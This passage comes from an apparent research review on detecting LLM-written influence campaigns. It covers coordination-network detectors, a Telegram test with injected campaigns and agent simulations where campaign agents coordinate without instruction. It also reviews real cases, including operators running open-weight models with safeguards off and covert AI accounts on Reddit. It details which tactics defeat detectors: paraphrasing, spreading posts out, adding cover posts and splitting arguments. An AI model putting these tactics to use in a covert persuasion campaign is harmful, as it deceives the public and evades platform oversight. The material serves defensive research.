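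Combining the traces helped much more. The researchers built a network by connecting accounts that were similar on any of the five traces. They then scored each account by its centrality, which is high if the account is connected to many well-connected accounts. This raised the ROC-AUC to 0.84. A classifier trained on labelled accounts' positions in the network reached 0.95.

These two figures may be too high because the researchers had every tweet from the operations' accounts but only a sample from the others. In the Chinese data, they had about 2,700 tweets per operation account and 46 per comparison account. An account with 2,700 tweets has many more chances to match another account's links or retweets. The labels may also favour this method, since Twitter could have found some of the accounts through their coordination.

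Detectors can also do well when they judge state-backed accounts one at a time. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* describes a neural network that classified Russian "troll" accounts from the 2016 US election using only their sequences of actions. Its ROC-AUC for accounts was 0.91, higher than that of earlier behavioural methods but lower than that of methods that read the posts. This result and those of Luceri and colleagues come from different sets of accounts, so comparing them doesn't show which approach is better.

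*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) tested whether coordination networks could separate operations from ordinary coordinated activity on Twitter. The networks did so reliably when the pattern was already known, but performed worse on unfamiliar campaigns and on legitimate communities.

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns on several continents that faked grassroots support and found very similar patterns in all of them. The suggested reason is that hired participants don't care about the cause, and many therefore put little effort into making their accounts different. The similarity may not persist when a language model does the work, because it can write in many different voices almost as easily as in one.

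### LLM-written campaigns among real channels

There is no public list of LLM-driven operations comparable to Twitter's old archive, so in *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added their own campaigns to a copy of real Telegram data, without posting anything to Telegram. The data came from 195 public channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025.

Most of Antonakaki and Ioannidis's campaigns had ten invented channels, each imitating the style of a real one. Each day, a channel published ten ordinary posts about the news as cover and four that pushed the campaign's story, such as a claim that a fictional relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers varied how the channels wrote and when they posted, and generated each campaign three times with new text and different channels to imitate.

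They tried five detectors. Two looked for posts made within an hour of each other, one for identical text and the other for identical links. A third looked for channels that often posted in the same two-minute periods. The last two compared posts made within six hours of each other. One looked for many shared words, and the other used embeddings to find similar meanings, even between Russian and English. The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC for separating the campaign's channels from the real ones.

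| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, half in English, vague claims, spread out | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
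| Paraphrased, vague claims, spread out, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Each channel in its own voice, vague claims, spread out, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Across all campaigns, the timing detector scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of one another, and 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. The detectors for identical text and shared links did just as badly when those signals were absent. Some scores are below 0.5, probably because real channels occasionally post identical text, while a paraphrasing campaign almost never does.

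An operator can easily make all three changes. The fox8 bots would have been easy to group because they all linked to the same few websites, but a more careful operator could have avoided that pattern.

Comparing wording worked better, but it missed more of the smaller campaigns and those with vague claims. With only five channels, its score on paraphrased posts fell to 0.63. It did unexpectedly well when each channel restated the claim in its own voice. One reason may be that the rewriting sometimes failed, leaving 3–6% of these campaigns' posts as exact copies.

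Comparing accounts by the meaning of their posts identified every campaign with four posts a day almost perfectly. It worked for campaigns in two languages, for small campaigns and during the Iran-Israel war, when the real channels were busiest.

### How a quiet campaign hides

The two campaigns with one post a day still scored 0.94 and 0.87, but these scores would have been of little use to an analyst. Antonakaki and Ioannidis checked the ten channels that the meaning-based detector ranked highest. When the posts were paraphrased, they found one campaign channel on average. When each channel wrote in its own voice, they found only one across all three versions of the campaign. Picking ten channels at random would have found about one campaign channel in every two attempts.

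The top ten can be this poor despite a ROC-AUC of 0.94 because there were so many real channels. That score means that 6% of the real channels, or about 12, outranked a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten.

The scoring formula helps to explain why posting less often is so effective. The detector counts the matching posts between two channels and adjusts for how much they publish:

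tie weight = matches ÷ √(posts by channel A × posts by channel B)

It then adds up each channel's five strongest ties. Without the adjustment, the highest scores went to large news channels, which inevitably publish many similar stories.

As an illustration, the table applies this formula to one week of each kind of campaign. It assumes that every campaign post has exactly one match on each of the other channels and that cover posts never match anything. The last row uses 45.5 cover posts a day, the average in a later experiment.

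| Campaign posts per day | Cover posts per day | Matches in a week | Total posts in a week | Tie weight | Five ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 28 | 98 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 77 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 45.5 | 28 | about 347 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The real channels measured over one week had a median score of 0.14 and a 90th percentile of 0.44. A busy campaign would therefore stand out clearly, while a quiet one would score about the same as the most similar tenth of real channels.

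The last row suggests that adding more cover posts would hide a busy campaign about as well as slowing it down, and a language model can write those posts cheaply. The extra activity might attract attention in other ways, but this detector wouldn't flag it.

### Real channels that resemble a campaign

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also measured how many real channels the detector would flag if an analyst lowered the threshold until it caught 80% of the campaign. For campaigns with four posts a day, it flagged at most 0.3% of real channels, which is less than one channel. For the quiet campaign in which each channel had its own voice, it flagged 16.6%, or roughly 32 real channels for every eight from the campaign, so only about one in five flagged channels would be part of the campaign.

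The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. On the quiet campaign, the detector flagged about 30% of channels devoted to "alternative geopolitics" and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The wording-based detector had a different bias. During the war, it flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels (five of only eight) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. A platform that acted on these results could penalise one side of a conflict.

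The channels most at risk of being falsely flagged as coordinated were those that relay the same news agencies or echo the same governments. Some of these flags may be correct. Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted every real channel as uncoordinated, but nobody knows whether that is true, and state-aligned outlets that repeat one another could well be coordinating.

False alarms would probably be more common on a large platform. In this test, each channel's score depended on its five closest matches among about 200 others. Among a million accounts, an innocent account's five closest matches would be much more similar to it. Researchers can limit this by comparing only accounts that discuss the same subject, but those accounts are also the most likely to say similar things.

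Short messages on a popular subject can easily resemble one another. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* used embeddings to find near-copies among real tweets about #StopTheSteal, the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. It grouped 14,213 tweets into suspected campaigns, but only 2,276 of those tweets were in groups of five or more. A group of two or three similar tweets could easily come from people repeating a slogan.

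### Why meaning outlasted timing

On fox8-23, TRACE-Bot's activity features identified bots better than machine-text scores did, but in the Telegram test, text was the more durable evidence. These results are compatible because comparing meanings can detect a shared argument rather than signs of a language model. An operator can change the wording or the schedule without weakening the campaign, but dropping the argument the campaign exists to spread is harder.

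Luceri and colleagues' weak result for text may not contradict this, because they measured similarity differently. They connected two accounts that had posted even one pair of similar tweets within a year of each other, and weighted the connection by how similar the matching tweets were, not how many there were. Two supporters of the same party will eventually post similar tweets, but few will do so 28 times in a week. Luceri and colleagues also excluded retweets from the text comparison, though some of the operations may have relied heavily on them.

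The Telegram campaigns were also unusually easy to find by meaning, because all ten channels restated the same claim at about the same time, several times a day. A real operation could divide the argument between its accounts. Dana could complain about electricity bills while other accounts posted about water supplies, noise or farmland, and together they would campaign against data centres without posting many matching messages. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test a campaign like this. The perfect scores therefore show that paraphrasing and translation are not enough to hide a repeated message, but they do not show that an operator has to repeat one.

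### When the other accounts use language models too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulation, where one language model wrote the posts of 100 channels based on real ones. Another 20 channels, run by governments and state media, replayed their real posts. Every detector failed in the simulation. The meaning-based detector scored only about 0.6, compared with 1.00 on the same kind of paraphrased campaign in real data. To catch 80% of the campaign's ten channels, it had to flag more than half of the other 120.

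Part of the reason is that the campaign's channels now published 45.5 cover posts a day, which diluted their matches. But the main reason is that the simulated channels were far too similar to one another. Their median score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels they were based on. Even the busy campaign in the illustration scored only 1.43, so it would look unusually independent among the simulated channels.

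Simulations can therefore make detectors look better or worse than they are. Unrealistic links between accounts probably helped the graph detectors on BotSim-24, while the unrealistic similarity between channels made the detectors here fail.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the same thing could happen on real platforms as more people write with language models. That is plausible, but the simulation exaggerates the risk because its channels all used the same model and reacted to the same official news. Real people use different models and usually have something of their own to say.

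In some runs, ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, and between 10 and 15 of them began repeating its claims in their own words. The detector also wrongly flagged many of these channels as part of the campaign. On a real platform, this would mean accusing people whom an operation had deceived. Comparing text alone can't distinguish their accounts from the operation's own, but the age of the accounts or the order in which they took up the claim might.

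### Adding up machine-text scores across accounts

Researchers can also look for groups of posts that a language model probably wrote. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged machine-text scores within each account. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines the scores by account, period and topic. Combining them by period or topic could expose a campaign even if each of its accounts posted only once, which would leave nothing to average within an account.

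Suppose a detector catches 70% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. It would be unreliable on any single post. But if 1,000 people post about electricity prices in an hour and a campaign adds 100 machine-written posts, the detector will flag about 270 posts. If people had written all 1,100, it would flag about 220, and that number would usually vary by only about 13 by chance. The extra 50 are therefore strong evidence that something has changed. If the campaign added only ten posts, the detector would flag about five more than expected, too few to distinguish from chance.

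In an earlier study, *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence on volume. Unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign, provided it released a large amount of artificial content at once. A slow campaign would therefore be hard to find with this method, as it was with the comparison of meanings.

In the 2026 study, Grimme generated messages with GPT, placed them in real streams of posts and tested several detectors. A RoBERTa-based classifier did best, and combining its scores revealed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and signs of coordination across users, periods and topics.

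The election result is harder to interpret than the controlled tests, because nobody knows which of the real posts came from a campaign. A major news event could also lead many honest people to post machine-written text about the same subject on the same day. A sudden rise in such text is a good reason to investigate a topic, but investigators would still need other evidence that the accounts were working together.

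### Agents that coordinate without a script

An operator might try to avoid all these signals by giving each account its own AI agent and never telling the agents to work together. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* that the agents may coordinate anyway. The researchers simulated a social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, all run by language models. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

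The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, each three times. In the simplest, the campaign agents knew their goal but not who else shared it. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they met regularly to discuss results and agree on a strategy. The table compares the campaign agents in each version with the ordinary users. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean the accounts are more similar.

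| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Most of the difference from ordinary users was already present when the agents knew only their goal. In that version, 82% of their re-shares were of posts by other campaign agents, which made up only nine of the 49 other accounts. The hashtag probably helped them find one another, since nobody else was using it at first. Knowing their teammates raised the figure to 96%.

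These results suggest that a shared goal can produce coordination signals even if the operator never plans them. However, the comparison probably exaggerates how easy such a network would be to detect. Half of the ordinary users opposed the campaign's politics, and all had varied profiles based on real people, while the ten campaign agents had the same instructions. A fairer test would compare the agents with genuine supporters of the same candidate, who would also make similar arguments and share one another's posts.

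Orlando and colleagues measured similarity but did not test whether a detector could find the agents. They also gave the agents no reason to hide. An operator could tell each agent to avoid its teammates' posts, use different hashtags and spend most of its time on other subjects. This would reduce the campaign's reach, because the agents would spread one another's messages less.

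## How have real LLM-assisted operations been found?

Researchers have run most tests so far on accounts they made themselves or that someone had already identified. Investigators looking for a new operation don't know in advance which accounts belong to it, but they may have evidence that academics lack, such as login records or the prompts an operator typed into ChatGPT. The first clue is public in only three of the ten cases compared below, and in none of those three was it an account's history, its activity or the wording of its posts. Published cases therefore can't show whether account behaviour or text works better on a live platform, but they suggest that private records are often more useful than either.

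### What operators type into ChatGPT

An AI company can see what its customers ask for. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that criticised a Taiwanese influencer, among other targets. OpenAI detected it because ChatGPT accounts were generating social media posts in bulk. The operators had also used ChatGPT to draft their performance reviews, and one mentioned in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department.

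The two Chinese operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report left similar evidence. In the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments that would pass as the views of ordinary Americans. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They also disclosed their methods to OpenAI by having ChatGPT edit their work reports. One report explained how to keep fake Facebook accounts alive by giving them believable daily lives, preparing backups and keeping each account's activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. These steps were meant to hide the evidence that most account-based detectors use.

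These clues vary widely in strength. Many honest people use a VPN or ask for text in a second language, but a work report that describes the deception is much harder to explain innocently.

Some LLM-written material in influence operations never reaches a social network. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes how Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Detectors that examine posts or accounts could not find a planning document like this.

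An AI company can also compare a post with the text its own model produced for a particular customer, rather than rely on a machine-text detector. Outsiders can't make this comparison. If the wording is distinctive, a match is strong evidence even for a short comment. Heavy editing or the use of another company's model would defeat the comparison.

In the second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI combined this kind of evidence with public behaviour. It found X accounts that posted ChatGPT's output, and another group that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of the second group appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly interacted with the first group and amplified its posts. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the tweet, and all looked inauthentic. They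 were all created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times.

This is the clearest use of account history and coordination signals in any of the ten cases. A text detector could not have linked the two groups through ChatGPT, because only one of them used it. The accounts were very crude, and X had apparently suspended them all without OpenAI's help. It is unclear whether the same approach would have worked on older accounts with real followers.

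### Operations run by people

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". People ran both, so there was little automation for a bot detector to find.

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors and less often to generate fake material, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also ran a sham research centre that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and did much of its research in good faith. A perfect machine-text detector would have cleared their articles,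 and any social media accounts they had were genuine and would presumably have looked it.

The operation's widest-reaching deception didn't depend on bots either. The operators reported that they impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to news of it. OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they did not cause. Operators' reports to their bosses are therefore good evidence that an operation exists, but they don't reliably show what it achieved.

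The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Each journalist published roughly one article a month, an ordinary pace for a freelancer. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. A machine-text detector might have flagged this text, but that alone would not have shown that the journalists were fake.

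The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which is closer to the account activity that most detection research covers. Antoniuk reports that the comments attracted few likes, views or replies. Across the campaigns it examined, OpenAI found that false stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, so a good account detector would have found mainly the less successful part of these operations.

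In both cases, OpenAI had prompts in Russian or Persian, VPN connections and internal reports. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

### What open-weight models remove

If an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers, no AI company receives the prompts, stores the output or can cut off the operator's access. An operator who rents the same model from a hosting company may still leave records with that company.

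In the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report that groups in China, Iran and Israel built agents from Chinese open models, in most cases with the safeguards turned off. US officials told them that the agents opened the accounts and coordinated their messages. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reprints much of the article, adds that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed these accounts.

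The officials and researchers who spoke to the Times called the campaigns crude, but the article doesn't identify the signs that exposed them. US intelligence, technology companies and security experts first noticed the activity and then worked out who was behind it. Evidence for one of these tasks may be useless for the other. For example, a shared device could show that accounts belong together without showing that a government runs them.

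An operation that runs an open-weight model can still be found. The Israeli firm IntelEye used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its accounts still came to the attention of social media companies and US intelligence. An operation has to act through accounts, and the platform keeps its own records of them. The Jerusalem Post reported that most of the accounts IntelEye bought didn't work, but it isn't clear whether the platforms had blocked them or the sellers had supplied bad ones.

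A leak exposed GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents about its apparent use of AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The company used tools including DeepSeek's open model to create artificial personas. The researchers wrote that the company could produce content that avoids detection, but the documents are not a test of any detector.

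Operators still use closed models. OpenAI found it ironic that Chinese operators used ChatGPT in campaigns against American AI, because China's strategy for such work emphasises running open-weight models locally. Operators also divide their work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. An AI company may therefore have records of only one step of an operation, but that can be enough to identify the operation if the step is writing a weekly report to the operators' boss.

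### Records that platforms and governments hold

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who spent years analysing fake networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, lists IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts as signals that platforms could see and outside researchers could not. Platforms also hold the phone number or email address used to register each account. They have a payment record too if an operator buys advertisements, as the Data Center Bandwagon team planned to do on Facebook.

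Suppose Dana and the 30 other accounts paraphrase their posts and spread them over a week, so that nothing public connects them. The platform's logs might still show that the 31 accounts log in from four phones, and that 25 of them registered with numbers from the same reseller. Eight supposed strangers from different towns rarely share a phone, although families do. A shared VPN address would be much weaker evidence, because thousands of unrelated customers may use it. The operator could buy more phones, but that costs far more than asking a model for another paraphrase.

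Nearly all of these records describe accounts and the links between them rather than the text the accounts post. Account evidence may therefore have a larger advantage over text for platforms than it does in academic tests, which use only public data. But nobody outside the platforms can measure this advantage, and the platforms have not published a comparison.

Governments can obtain some of these records through the courts. In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 X accounts and seized two domain names belonging to a Russian bot farm. The state broadcaster RT had developed the farm, and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used AI to create profiles, many of them of supposed Americans, and used them to promote pro-Russian messages. The department did not say in its announcement how investigators first found the farm. It described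 AI's role mainly as creating profiles, so it isn't clear that a language model wrote the posts.

X disclosed even less in August 2026. Its statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, described a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, only 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Calling them a single farm implies that X had found something connecting the accounts, but the company did not say what. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no further detail about the operators, their ties to China, their reach or what the other accounts were doing.

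The statement did not establish that a language model was involved either. DiResta thinks some of the accounts may belong to the network that OpenAI had exposed nearly three months earlier, which would mean ChatGPT wrote some of the posts. The matching themes make this plausible, but many real Americans post on the same themes.

Twitter used to let outsiders check such claims. In October 2022 it gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The researchers found that 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. If X released similar data on the 200,000 accounts, researchers could compare how well account-history and text classifiers detected them. They would also need data on ordinary accounts from the same period, for the reasons that made fox8-23 hard to interpret.

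### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some took on invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

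The experiment was not a state campaign, but unlike the other cases, it has a complete count of the accounts, including those that Reddit missed. The often-repeated figure that Reddit's systems removed 21 of the 34 accounts, or 62%, comes from the researchers themselves. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of the 404 Media article, says that automated spam filters "eventually shadowbanned" them. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users, usually without telling its owner, so "removed" is slightly misleading. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, gave no number that would confirm the researchers' figure. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes his statement that the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts".

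Neither side has disclosed what triggered the filters. They may have reacted to new accounts, shared network addresses, repetitive wording or something else. A very high posting rate seems an unlikely trigger, because if the 1,783 comments came from all 34 accounts, each account averaged about 52, or fewer than one every two days. Without knowing the trigger, we can't credit the 21 shadowbans to either behavioural or text detection. The false-positive rate is unknown too, and the same filters may have hidden many genuine new users.

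Reddit flagged most of the accounts without recognising the operation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company said it did not know the experiment was happening. The forum's moderators found out only because the researchers told them, in what Ho (2025) describes as a planned disclosure step. An operator who did not intend to disclose the operation could have replaced the 21 accounts and continued.

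### Which operations become known

The table compares the evidence in all ten cases. The several campaigns in the New York Times investigation count as one case because the article gives the same limited information about how investigators noticed them.

| Operation | First clue | Other evidence reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bot farm on X, 2024 | Not given in the announcement | Search of 968 accounts, two seized domains | Government and company records |
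| Sneer Review, China, 2025 | Bulk generation of posts in ChatGPT | Performance reviews, prompts in Chinese | AI-company records |
| Zurich experiment on Reddit, 2025 | Researchers' own notice | Spam filters caught 21 of 34 accounts | Confession; filter signals not disclosed |
| GoLaxy, China, 2025 | Leaked documents | None | Leak |
| Data Center Bandwagon, China, 2026 | Not disclosed | Prompts, VPNs, work reports | AI-company records |
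| Tech and Tariffs, China, 2026 | Not disclosed | Prompts, VPNs, new accounts, shared quotes and reposts | AI-company records, account history, coordination |
| 200,000 accounts on X, 2026 | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed |
| AI agents in China, Iran and Israel, 2026 | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed |
| Dark Clark, Russia, 2026 | Not given in news reports | Prompts, VPNs, internal reports | AI-company records |
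| Bogus Bylines, Iran, 2026 | Not given in news reports | Prompts, VPNs, internal reports | AI-company records |

OpenAI investigated half of these cases, and it can find an operation through prompts only if the operators use its models. The number of rows with AI-company records therefore reflects who publishes reports at least as much as which evidence works best. No source credits a machine-text detector in any of the ten cases, but platforms may use such detectors without saying so.

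Known cases include only the operations that somebody caught, so they may overrepresent careless operators. If half of 100 operations were careless, and investigators found 40% of the careless ones but only 4% of the careful ones, they would know of 20 careless operations and two careful ones. Anyone studying those 22 would conclude that 91% of operators make obvious mistakes, when the true share is half. The real proportions are unknown, but mistakes are common among the published cases, such as the refusals that fox8 accidentally posted and the work reports that operators asked ChatGPT to edit.

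The same problem affects studies of trends. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* tracked inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The accounts halved their posting, and operators repurposed old accounts for new campaigns instead of creating more. If that is right, the accounts are now harder for single-account detectors to catch, because old accounts look more trustworthy and fewer posts leave less text and activity to analyse. The company also concludes that these operators are not widely using AI agents to open accounts, partly because the number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. That conclusion is weaker, because the count would miss any agents that passed as ordinary users.

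A platform could avoid the selection problem by planting its own LLM-driven accounts and recording which signal led to each one's detection. Unlike the Zurich researchers, it could have the accounts interact only with consenting users, and it would know why its filters had reacted.
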